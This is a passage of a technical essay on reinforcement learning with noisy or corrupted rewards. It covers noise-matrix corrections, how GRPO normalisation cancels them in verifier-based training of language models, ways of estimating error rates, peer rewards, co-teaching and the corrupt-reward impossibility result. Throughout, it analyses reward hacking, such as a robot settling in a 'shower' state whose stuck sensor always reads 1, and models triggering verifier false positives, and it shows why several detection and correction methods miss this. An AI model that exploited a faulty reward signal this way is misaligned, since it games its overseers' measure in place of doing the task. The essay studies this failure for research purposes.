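Unbiased rewards can still be very noisy. The two corrected values are 1/(1 − a − b) apart, which grows without limit as a + b approaches 1. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the corrected reward in a state whose true reward is 0 has a standard deviation of 0.57. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues bound the variance by 4/(1 − a − b)², which is 8.2 here. That bound is loose, because the corrected reward takes only two values, 1.43 apart, so its variance can't exceed 0.51.

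They also bound the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum in every state. The bound grows with the number of states and actions, with 1/ε², and with 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix. With two reward levels, det(C) = (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab = 1 − a − b, which is J from the previous section. The bound is therefore about 2 times its noise-free value at J = 0.7, 11 times at J = 0.3 and 100 times at J = 0.1.

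The correction multiplies both the difference between good and bad states and the noise by 1/J. Their ratio is the same as in the uncorrected rewards, so the correction itself does not cause this drawback. Wang and colleagues also propose mixing corrected and uncorrected rewards to reduce the variance, but this restores some of the bias.

The sample bound also assumes a generative model, a simulator from which the learner can request a sample of any action in any state. The learner does not have to reach a state before sampling from it, so the bound leaves out the extra samples that exploration would require. The convergence theorem does not assume a generative model, but it does not bound how long learning takes.

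In 2020 Wang and colleagues reported that their method raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some experiments it beat training on the true rewards, perhaps, they suggested, because the noise caused extra exploration. These results are now mainly of historical interest. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* criticises earlier methods for strong assumptions, such as knowing the perturbation in advance. Two research groups have since adapted the correction to language models, where what it can achieve depends on how the algorithm treats rewards.

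### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

With constant error rates, the corrected reward is the observed reward multiplied by 1/J and shifted by −a/J. Mathematicians call this an affine change. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J:

(r̂ᵢ − mean r̂) / std r̂ = [(r̃ᵢ − mean r̃)/J] / [(std r̃)/J] = (r̃ᵢ − mean r̃) / std r̃

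For example, four responses with observed rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their corrected rewards are 1.14, 1.14, −0.29 and −0.29, with a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.71. These give the same advantages, apart from a negligible difference due to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a + b is above 1, however, J is negative and the correction reverses the sign of every advantage, as it should.

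Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The factor 1/J therefore remains, and the advantages in the example grow from ±0.5 to ±0.71, which has the same effect as a larger step size.

Any correction that depends only on a binary reward also amounts to a shift and a rescaling. If it assigns f(0) to rejected responses and f(1) to accepted ones, the corrected reward is f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]r̃. In training by policy gradient, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses must still sum to 1. For any single prompt, the correction therefore changes the length of the average update but not its direction, provided that f(1) is larger than f(0).

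The correction can still affect training in other ways. A longer step on the reward gives the KL penalty less relative weight, and different step lengths on different prompts change which prompts training emphasises. The correction can also change how much updates vary around their average and how often they reach the clipping limit.

### Cai and colleagues' corrections

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a backward and a forward correction for RLVR. The backward correction gives an unbiased estimate of the clean policy gradient and needs both error rates. The forward correction reweights the gradient terms so that the update points, on average, in the direction of the clean gradient, and it needs only b.

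Knowing b alone can be enough. Suppose each accepted response gets a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of b − 1. Correct responses then have an average weight of (1 − b)b + b(b − 1) = 0, and incorrect ones have an average weight of ab + (1 − a)(b − 1) = −(1 − a − b). On average, training lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of correct ones. The false-positive rate a affects only the size of the average update. However, these weights equal r̃ − (1 − b), the observed reward minus a constant, so the uncorrected reward gives the same average update.

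Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward one converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. A plausible reason is that it does not divide by J, so its weights stay small when J is small.

Gupta and Joshi state that both corrections come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. Applied there, they change the advantages, but the argument about binary rewards still holds, at least approximately in large groups, so the average update for each prompt keeps its direction.

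The measured gains vary widely. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats. This error was systematic, and a correction based on one overall rate does not identify which rejected answers had the wrong format, so the improvement probably came from one of the side effects above, such as steadier updates. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Such small gains are unsurprising, since Cai and colleagues measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, and at those rates backward correction multiplies the rewards by only 1.12.

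### El Mansouri and colleagues' correction

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, an ICML paper, recognise that standard normalisation cancels the backward correction. Gupta and Joshi describe this method too as acting after normalisation, but the published algorithm works differently. It corrects the rewards first, subtracts the group's mean and then replaces the usual divisor. For Dr. GRPO the divisor is 1. For GRPO it is an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. The square of that estimate is

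Z = Var(r̂) − [r̄ b(1 − b) + (1 − r̄) a(1 − a)] / (1 − a − b)²

where r̄ is the group's mean corrected reward. The subtracted term is the variance that random flips add.

The new divisor changes how much weight each prompt gets in training. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, noise shrinks GRPO's average update to 70% of its noise-free size on a prompt the model solves half the time, and to 23% on one it solves 99% of the time. Using the corrected rewards and dividing by the true standard deviation restores both updates to full size, which could reverse much of the slowdown late in training.

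Z is unreliable in small groups. If a verifier with these rates accepts one response out of eight, Z is −0.09. A variance cannot be negative, so the algorithm substitutes a small positive constant. When all eight responses are wrong, the verifier accepts exactly one of them in about a third of groups. If the constant is tiny, that wrong response receives a very large advantage.

The formula for Z also assumes that errors within a group are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines this assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among verifier failures in groups of eight, though the shared difficulty of a prompt may explain part of it. Errors that occur together add less spread within a group than the formula subtracts, so the divisor is too small. The proof that r̂ is unbiased does not require independence, because it concerns one response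 at a time.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method with reward models, which are networks trained to score responses, and converted the scores to 0 or 1. Their largest gain on mathematics came from training Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. Accuracy rose 6.7 points, from 52.52% to 59.21%. The other three combinations of language model and reward model gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming tasks, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

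For AceMath-7B-RM they estimated a = 0.020 and b = 0.392, so J is 0.588. With Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies the reward part of the update by 1.70 and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Uncorrected training would make the same updates if the KL penalty were multiplied by 0.588 and the learning rate by 1.70. The Adam optimiser removes most of the difference in step size, so the correction's main remaining effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Tuning that penalty without the correction may therefore achieve some of the 6.7-point gain. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, so weakening the penalty is a sensible response to noise. But a fair test of the correction would compare it with uncorrected training at a well-chosen penalty.

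The results for standard GRPO also give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. They come from training Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K:

| reward model | uncorrected | corrected, usual divisor | corrected, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47% | 72.82% | 79.12% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37% | 73.13% | 75.18% |

El Mansouri and colleagues take the middle column as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm and that the new divisor is necessary. But according to their own derivation, the first two columns describe the same algorithm, so the 3.65-point difference between them in the first row must come from chance or from some detail other than the correction. That difference is larger than the 2.65 points by which the full method beats uncorrected training in the same row.

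Experiments with deliberately flipped rewards gave similar results. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.84% without correction and 71.04% with it, but only 65.69% when the rewards had no errors. Removing bias cannot explain why correction beat error-free training, since the average update is the same in both. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. Chance is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi list the paper among those whose central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge. They also note that restoring clipping, which the main experiments left out, raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points in a short test, nearly as much as correction's largest gain with real reward models.

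Heavy noise still lowers accuracy even when the correction uses the right error rates. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems, flips at a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 reduced accuracy from 52.24% to 24.87%, and correction raised it only to 31.58%. This fits the theory, because correcting the average reward does not restore the information that the flips destroyed.

### A state that always reads 1

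All these corrections assume that a and b are the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the rates in state s are a_s and b_s, while the correction still uses a and b. The average corrected reward is then

- (a_s − a) / (1 − a − b) if the true reward is 0
- (1 − b_s − a) / (1 − a − b) if the true reward is 1

These equal 0 and 1 only if the rates in that state match the ones in the formula. The house robot's shower, where the sensor always reads 1 but the true reward is 0, has a_s = 1. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 everywhere else, the averages are:

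| state | true reward | average observed reward | average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| useless | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| broken | 0 | 1.0 | 1.14 |

The broken state has the highest average with or without correction. Correction widens its lead over the good state from 0.10 to 0.14, because the correction compensates for false negatives that never occur in the broken state. Forward weights have the same flaw. A response that the verifier always accepts gets a weight of 0.1, while correct responses average 0.

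In a fixed dataset, the damage depends on how much of the data comes from the broken state. If 1% does, the average error in the corrected reward is 0.01 × 1.14, or about 0.01. A classifier that learned the wrong answer in that state would be wrong on about 1% of new cases, because new cases come from the same distribution as the dataset.

An agent that maximises the corrected reward will go to the broken state and stay there if it can. It then visits that state 100 times as often as the state appears in the dataset, and the average error rises from 0.01 to 1.14. It loses 1 unit of true reward per step compared with an agent that stays in the good state. After 1,000 steps, its corrected return is 1,143 and its true return is 0.

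The convergence theorem for Q-learning still holds, but the algorithm converges to the best policy for the wrong rewards. At γ = 0.99, staying in the broken state has a value of 114, compared with 100 for staying in the good state. The theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so an agent that meets its conditions is certain to find the broken state if it can reach it.

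Measuring only the overall rates can hide the problem completely. Suppose designers measure a on data with a true reward of 0, and 1% of those data come from the broken state. If a_s is 0.192 in the other states, the overall rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.192 = 0.20. A correction with a = 0.20 has an average error of zero on those data, because small errors in the opposite direction in the other states offset the large error in the broken state. The errors no longer cancel once the agent changes how often it visits each state.

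If the designers know the error rates in each state, they can correct the rewards in each state separately. This would work for a room where a is 0.3 instead of 0.05, but not for the broken state, where a_s = 1 and b_s = 0. Those two rates sum to 1, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula divides by zero. A sensor that always reads 1 gives no information about the true reward, so the designers would need another source of feedback for that state.

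A wrong answer key has a similar effect in RLVR, because its errors are the same every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that Cai and colleagues' forward correction did not help with such errors, even when it used the true noise rates. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested either group's correction on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

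## Estimating the error rates from the agent's own data

The corrections for random errors require the rates a and b, which practitioners rarely know in advance. With a fixed dataset, they can estimate the rates from the noisy labels if they make one more assumption about the data. An agent can try something similar by comparing the rewards it receives on repeated visits to the same state. This works when errors vary from visit to visit, but if a sensor makes the same mistake every time, the comparison can't reveal it because the rewards all agree.

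### Why noisy labels alone do not reveal the rates

With two classes, the most that noisy data can reveal about an input x is how likely its recorded label is to be 1:

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = a + (1 − a − b) p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the true label is 1. Suppose the left-hand side ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 over a dataset. The error rates could be a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, with p(x) running from 0 to 1. There could also be no errors, with p(x) itself running from 0.2 to 0.9 because even the clearest inputs are ambiguous. Rates of a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 fit just as well, with p(x) running from 0.12 to 0.94. With more data, we could measure the left-hand side more precisely, but we still could not tell which of these explanations is correct.

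Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of data. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that the noise transition matrix is not identifiable when the clean probabilities are also unknown, because different pairs of matrix and clean probabilities can have the same product. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) illustrates this by splitting a matrix T into a product T₁T₂. The noise matrix could be T, or it could be T₁ with T₂ absorbed into the clean probabilities.

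### Anchor points, trusted labels and agreement

The usual extra assumption is that every class has anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to it. *Dual T* (2020) describes the standard estimator, in which a practitioner trains a classifier to predict the recorded labels, looks for an anchor point of each class, and uses the predictions there to estimate the error rates. In the example, the recorded label is 1 with probability 0.2 for an input that is certainly a 0, so a = 0.2, and with probability 0.9 for an input that is certainly a 1, so b = 0.1. The assumption excludes the other two explanations because it requires p(x) to reach both 0 and 1.

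This estimator relies on the classifier's probabilities at single inputs, which can be badly wrong. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026), the best achievable error at a single input shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of input dimensions and α a measure of smoothness. With α = 1 and only ten dimensions, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data.

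Their alternative pools many inputs. For each class, it learns a rule that accepts at least a share γ of the inputs, with as few as possible whose recorded label is another class. It then counts the recorded labels among the accepted inputs to estimate the error rates. One part of the estimation error shrinks like 1/√(γn), so halving it takes four times as much data. The other part is a bias from accepted inputs that belong to another class. With two classes, the bound multiplies that contamination by 2/(1 − a − b), so estimation gets harder as the labels become less informative. De Juan and colleagues describe these as the first guarantees of this kind for finite samples. The guarantees require independent examples, errors that depend only on the true class, and a matrix in which each recorded label is most likely when it is correct.

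Anchor points are unnecessary if experts relabel a small set of examples, because the practitioner can count how often the recorded labels differ from these trusted ones. With 400 true zeros and a = 0.2, the standard error of the estimate is 2 percentage points. Counting separately for each group of inputs can also reveal systematic errors.

Agreement between annotators can replace trusted labels, an idea that Wang and colleagues trace to Dawid and Skene (1979). Suppose all annotators have the same a and b, and their errors are independent given the true label. The three unknowns are a, b and the share of true 1s. Two annotators supply only two useful numbers, how often each answers 1 and how often both do. A third annotator adds how often all three answer 1, and these three numbers determine the unknowns if a + b is below 1. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*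 (2023) credits Liu and colleagues with deriving identifiability from a theorem by Kruskal. It uses correlated labels of other classes in place of extra annotators.

The annotators' errors must be independent for this to work. If three annotators all mistake the dog in a washed-out photo for a cat, their agreement wrongly counts as evidence that the label "cat" is right.

### Majority votes over repeated rewards

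Wang and colleagues adapted the agreement method to agents. Their algorithm stores the rewards it observes for each state-action pair. Once it has enough, it takes the most frequent reward for each pair as the true one and counts how often the observed rewards differ from it. Pooled over all pairs, these counts give an estimate of the noise transition matrix. The algorithm uses this estimate to correct the rewards and updates it as more rewards arrive.

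If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a state with a true reward of 1 yields about 900 ones and 100 zeros over 1,000 visits. The majority reading is 1, and the share of readings that disagree with it correctly gives b = 0.1. The method is less reliable with few visits. After three visits to a state whose true reward is 0, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and the algorithm then treats any correct reading as an error.

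Majority voting also requires both error rates to be below one half, which is stricter than a + b < 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the observed rewards still rank policies correctly in episodes of equal length. But most readings in a worthless state are 1, so the vote gets every such state wrong, however often the agent visits it.

The true reward must also be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always earns the same true reward. The rewards from a slot machine that really pays out on 30% of plays look exactly like those from a machine that never pays but has a false-positive rate of 0.3. The majority vote for the first machine is therefore 0, and the method counts every real payout as an error. If all the data came from such machines, the correction would reduce their average reward to zero.

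In experiments, using estimated rates instead of the true ones hurt performance surprisingly little. On Atari games, the gains at error rates of 10% and 30% were 84.6% and 80.8% with estimated rates, and 70.4% and 119.8% with the true rates. Chance may explain much of the difference, since estimation did better in one case and worse in the other, and Wang and colleagues trained only three policies per game. For large state spaces, where states rarely repeat exactly, the researchers had to adapt the method. They divided the states of one control task into 16,000 cells and treated neighbouring frames of an Atari game as one state.

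Repetition is even less useful in RLVR. A language model seldom writes the same long response twice, and a deterministic verifier would score it the same way each time, so there would be no disagreements to count. Gupta and Joshi describe training methods that base the reward on a majority vote across the policy's different responses rather than on an answer key. If a model answers 21 to a problem in 60% of its responses and the correct 12 in 30%, that reward will reinforce 21.

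### A broken state with an estimated error rate of zero

The house robot's shower defeats the majority vote completely. Suppose the robot visits three states 1,000 times each, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 everywhere but in the broken one:

| state | true reward | ones observed | majority | disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 900 | 1 | 100 |
| useless | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| broken | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |

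The broken state gets an estimated error rate of zero, although all of its readings are wrong. These readings also distort the pooled estimates. The algorithm estimates a = 200/1,000 = 0.2, while the actual false-positive rate over the two worthless states is 1,200/2,000 = 0.6. It estimates b = 100/2,000 = 0.05, half the real rate in the good state, because it counts the broken state's 1,000 readings as correct. Rewards corrected with these estimates average 0.93 in the good state and 1.07 in the broken one, so the robot still prefers the broken state.

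The estimate gets worse as the robot acts on it. After 100,000 visits to the broken state, with the other counts unchanged, the algorithm estimates that 0.3% of all rewards are wrong, while the actual figure is 98%.

Three annotators can judge the same image independently, but 1,000 visits to the broken state all produce the same error, so the independence assumption fails here.

### Learning without an estimate: peer rewards

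Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, tried to avoid estimation altogether. They warn that a poor estimate of the matrix can lead an agent into unexpected states, where errors in the rewards then accumulate. Their peer reward is the observed reward minus another observed reward r̃′, which the algorithm draws at random from all pairs of state and action. If a share m of those pairs has a true reward of 1, the average peer reward is

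E[r̃ − r̃′] = [a + (1 − a − b) r] − [a + (1 − a − b) m] = (1 − a − b)(r − m)

The false-positive rate a cancels, leaving the true reward, shifted and rescaled. The algorithm does not take either error rate as input, but it works only if the errors depend only on the true reward, a + b is below 1, and the rule for drawing r̃′ is fixed, so that m stays constant while the policy changes.

The uncorrected reward is also a shifted and rescaled version of the true one, so in episodes of equal length the peer reward doesn't improve the ranking of policies. It does help when an agent could collect false positives by wandering, because useless steps now have a negative average reward. But it can also reward an agent for ending an episode too early. Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5, and an agent earns a true reward on a third of its steps. Its average peer reward is 0.7 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −0.12 per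 step, so it does better by ending the episode, even though continuing would earn more true reward. The proof in the supplement to *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* adds the same constant over infinitely many steps, so it does not cover episodes that the agent can cut short.

Subtracting a random reward also adds variance. Subtracting an average, as GRPO does within each group, gives a similar shift with less randomness.

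Peer rewards did not consistently improve final performance in the experiments. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared the methods over ten runs, subtracting 0.2 times the random reward rather than the full amount used in the proof. With 40% of rewards flipped, agents averaged 191.8 with peer rewards, 185.5 with uncorrected rewards and 179.2 with rewards corrected by an estimated matrix. With 30% flipped, the scores were 174.1, 177.1 and 192.2, in the same order. Peer rewards did speed up learning in both cases.

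With more than two reward levels, the proof requires the probability of observing each wrong level to be the same whatever the true level is. The earlier example, in which 40% of 2s appear as 0 but 1s never do, breaks this condition. Subtracting a constant would not fix that example, because the worse policy would still score higher. It would not fix the broken state either, because that state's reading of 1 would still exceed the good state's average of 0.9 after the same constant is subtracted from both.

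### Learning without an estimate: the distributional reward critic

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault train a second neural network alongside the agent. The network divides the range of rewards into intervals and predicts, from the state, the action and the next state, how likely the observed reward is to fall into each. The method treats the most probable interval as the one containing the true reward and moves the observed reward into it. The network can generalise between similar states, so the agent needn't return to exactly the same one. A more general version also estimates the range of rewards and the number of intervals.

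This method handles the example with three levels, because a true 2 still appears as 2 in most cases. The network needs no error rates, but it assumes that errors depend only on the true reward and that, for every true reward, the most frequent reading is the correct interval. With two levels, this means a and b must both be below one half, as for majority voting.

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault tested both versions on simulated robots in 48 combinations of task, noise and number of intervals. Each version had the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of them. The assumption that the correct interval is the most frequent reading can fail under heavy noise. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, with six reward intervals, the basic version scored 2,154.6 when the noise moved half the rewards to a wrong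 interval, but −3.0 when it moved 70%. At 70%, the correct interval keeps only 30% of the readings, and a wrong one can receive more than that if the rest are unevenly spread. With ten intervals, the basic version still scored 1,372.5 at 70%.

The most frequent reading in the broken state is 1, so a network that fits its data well will predict 1 there. Generalisation from neighbouring states might lower the prediction at first, but this effect should fade as the agent returns and collects more readings of 1.

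### Why no method can work without assumptions

All these methods fail on the broken state, and Everitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can fix this in general. They considered a set of environments that includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any of these environments. They showed that every policy, including one that learns as it goes, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

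The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Take any true reward r(s) and corruption function C_s, and define

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The mirror environment turns good states into bad ones, but its corruption function undoes the change before the agent sees anything:

C⁻_s(r⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s))

The two environments have the same observed rewards and transitions in every state, so an agent behaves the same way in both, however long it explores.

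Suppose it collects a true return of G over t steps in the original. Since the two true rewards sum to 1 at every step, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m now be the highest and lowest returns that any policy could get in the original. The highest return in the mirror image is then t − m, which gives

- regret in the original: M − G
- regret in the mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

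The two regrets sum to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The worst policy in the original has regret M − m. Choosing the environment where M − m is largest completes the proof.

For example, suppose a robot can spend each of 100 steps in the shower or the kitchen, and both sensors read 1. Only the kitchen's reading is correct in the first environment, and only the shower's is correct in the second. A robot that spends 70 steps in the shower has a regret of 70 in the first environment and 30 in the second. Splitting its time equally gives a regret of 50 in both, and no strategy can guarantee less.

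This is the same identifiability problem as with noisy labels, since two explanations fit all the data. Everitt and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. The theorem leaves open whether a reasonable restriction on the corruption would be enough.

### Few corrupt states in an easy environment

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues considered environments with some states that the designers know to be safe and n risky states, only a few of which may be corrupt. They also made the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach any state and stay there as long as it likes, and that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

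They studied two idealised agents that start with a probability for every possible environment and update these probabilities as they learn. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other allows for corrupt rewards, so it treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. In the worst case, the average regret per step of both agents approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states and a regret of 1 would be a total loss. This limit is 0.9 with ten risky states and 0.999 with 1,000.

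The proof needs only two corrupt states. Let the possible rewards be 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Once the agent that reasons about corruption has visited every state, further visits give it no new information, because each state always shows the same reward. It then stays in some state s* that its beliefs favour. But the same observations also fit an environment in which s* has a true reward of only 1/n, while the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, and the environment still meets the conditions for an easy task. The agent earns 1/n per step when it could earn 1. If s* has the lowest observed reward, the agent loses as much even without corruption.

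This is a worst-case result, so reasoning about corruption can still help. If the agent's initial probabilities match the environments it meets, it does as well on average as any agent can with the same information. The proof also excludes some highly uniform initial probabilities that leave the agent without a single favourite state. Still, the worst case is plausible. Everitt and colleagues note that in the shower and the boat race, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be unlikely if states were corrupted at random.

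They say the difficulty arises because an agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state. If a state falsely shows a high reward, nothing the agent observes elsewhere can contradict that reward, unless designers add feedback about states other than the one the agent is in.

### Spiky corruption

One reply is that real corruption has more structure than these theorems assume. Wang and colleagues assume random errors that follow a fixed matrix, so, as they point out, their results don't contradict the impossibility theorem. But their assumption excludes the shower example. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) instead assume that true rewards change gradually between similar states, while corrupt rewards stand out as spikes. This assumption can include the shower.

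The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by at most that distance. Two states clash if their observed rewards differ by more. Each corrupt state must also clash more with the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state clashes with all other states. An algorithm can then find the corrupt states by ranking all states by how much they clash and removing them from the top until no clashes remain.

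This avoids the mirror-image argument. If the shower is the only corrupt state in the original, then in the mirror image the shower is not corrupt and nearly every other state is. But the shower still has the most clashes, so the rule that corrupt states must clash more excludes that mirror image.

Mancuso and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 cells where rewards rise from 6 to 10 towards a goal. Two corner cells show a reward of 11, although their true reward is 6. When distance is measured in steps along the grid, each of these cells clashes with eight others, while no uncorrupted cell clashes with more than two. An ordinary PPO agent went to a corrupt corner and earned a true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm, it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but took about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn.

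The method needs a meaningful distance, which is hard to find when rewards are 0 or 1. If 12 is the right answer to a problem and 13 is wrong, their true rewards differ by 1, so the distance between them must be at least 1. Observed rewards of 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so two such answers can never clash. In the boat race, the false reward may not stand out, because targets in the lagoon give points just as targets elsewhere on the course do.

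A learning agent also has fewer states to compare, because it sees only those on its own path, whereas the full version of the algorithm examines all states at once. A robot that spends a whole episode in the shower, for example, has nothing to compare its reading with. Mancuso and colleagues therefore require corrupt states to stand out on every path that any policy could take, which they acknowledge is a much stronger assumption. To guarantee an optimal policy, they also assume that some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, although the algorithm still succeeded on a second grid where no optimal policy could do so.

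### Estimates that expire as the policy changes

When errors depend on the state, the average error rates change with the policy, so an agent has to keep re-estimating them.

Discarding old data helps with this. Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm in a small environment that went through four pairs of error rates over 70,000 steps. The algorithm kept only recent rewards in memory, which let it adjust its estimates after each change. But the rates changed on a timetable, regardless of the agent's behaviour. The distributional reward critic provides evidence that a changing policy also makes data outdated. On HalfCheetah with error-free rewards, its general version scored 2,698.0 when it estimated the range of rewards from the latest 20 rounds of training, and 1,667.9 when it used all past data, because the many low rewards from early training kept the estimated maximum too low.

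A short memory has its own drawback, because a successful agent rarely encounters the cases needed to measure false positives, which are steps with a true reward of 0. If 98% of its steps have a true reward of 1, only about 20 of the latest 1,000 rewards come from such cases. Even if the algorithm could identify them, an estimate of a = 0.2 would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. And once an agent settles in the broken state, its memory soon contains only ones, so the estimated error rate is zero.

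Trusted labels also go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose designers check 500 rewards from an early policy that spends 0.1% of its time in the broken state. Their sample has a 61% chance of missing that state. If it does, and a later policy spends all its time there, the designers have no trusted labels for the rewards that policy receives.

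## Selecting clean samples by small loss and co-teaching

Unlike methods that correct for errors, which keep all the data, sample selection trains only on the examples whose labels are probably right. On fixed data, selection can work even when almost half the labels are wrong. For an agent, it can keep the wrong rewards and discard the right ones, because the rewards that look most reliable may come from a broken sensor.

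### How co-teaching works

The best-known selection method comes from Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*. It trains two neural networks at once on the same noisy dataset. They have the same architecture but start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 examples:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example.
2. Each network picks the examples with the smallest loss.
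3. Each network updates its weights on the examples that the other one picked.

A small loss suggests a correct label. Suppose a network assigns a photo a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". The logarithmic loss is 0.11 if the recorded label is "dog" and 3.9 if it is "cat".

The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch T (the T-th pass through the data) is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

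where τ is normally the share of wrong labels. If 45% are wrong, the networks keep 77.5% of each batch in the fifth epoch and 55% from the tenth epoch on. Han and colleagues assumed that the practitioner knows the error rate or can estimate it, and the choice of τ matters. On handwritten digits with 45% wrong labels, accuracy was 66.7% with τ at half the error rate, 87.6% with τ equal to it, 97.9% at 1.25 times and 69.5% at 1.5 times.

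The schedule relies on the observation that neural networks fit regular patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, a network has learned what most dogs look like but not that one particular dog is labelled "cat", so that example has a large loss. The networks must start dropping such examples before they memorise them. This order of learning is an empirical regularity, not a theorem, and Han and colleagues left theoretical guarantees to future work.

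Co-teaching uses a second network because a network that selects its own training examples also trains on its mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so one may reject a wrong label that the other accepted.

In 2018 the results were impressive. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with ordinary training and with forward correction based on an estimated noise transition matrix:

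| wrong labels | ordinary training | forward correction | co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 59.8% | 74.0% |
| 45%, each class mistaken for one other | 49.5% | 6.6% | 72.6% |

All these errors depended only on the true class. Systematic errors can defeat small-loss selection even on fixed data. If nearly every washed-out photo of a dog is labeled "cat", both networks can learn this regular pattern early, and the wrong labels then have a small loss.

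### Why a broken state has the smallest loss

Suppose the house robot uses two networks to predict the observed reward in each state, and trains only on the rewards they predict best. It has visited the shower 1,000 times and a good state five times. Every reading in both states was 1, but only the good state's readings are correct. For simplicity, assume each network starts by predicting 0.5 in every state and gives that guess the weight of two readings, so after n readings of 1, it predicts a 1 with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2).

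| state | visits | true reward | predicted probability of 1 | loss per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| broken | 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| good | 5 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.154 |

The correct readings have a loss about 150 times as large as the wrong ones. If the designers think that 20% of the rewards are wrong, the filter keeps the 804 readings with the smallest loss out of 1,005. All 804 come from the shower, and the filter discards the five correct readings. Knowing the actual error rate of 99.5% would not help, because the filter would then keep five readings, also from the shower.

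More visits to the good state do not solve this. If its sensor misses one reward in ten, the prediction there settles at 0.9, and a correct reading still has a loss of 0.105 after thousands of visits. In the shower, where the sensor is stuck at 1, the loss keeps falling towards zero. Small-loss selection therefore favours the shower's readings, because they are easier to predict.

In a fixed dataset, wrong labels stand out because they are usually a minority among similar examples. But the robot collects its own data, and its visits to the shower make the wrong readings the majority.

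Adding a second network does not help, because both networks learn from the same sensor. Their different starting weights make them disagree about labels that only one of them has memorised by chance, but both soon learn to predict 1 in the shower.

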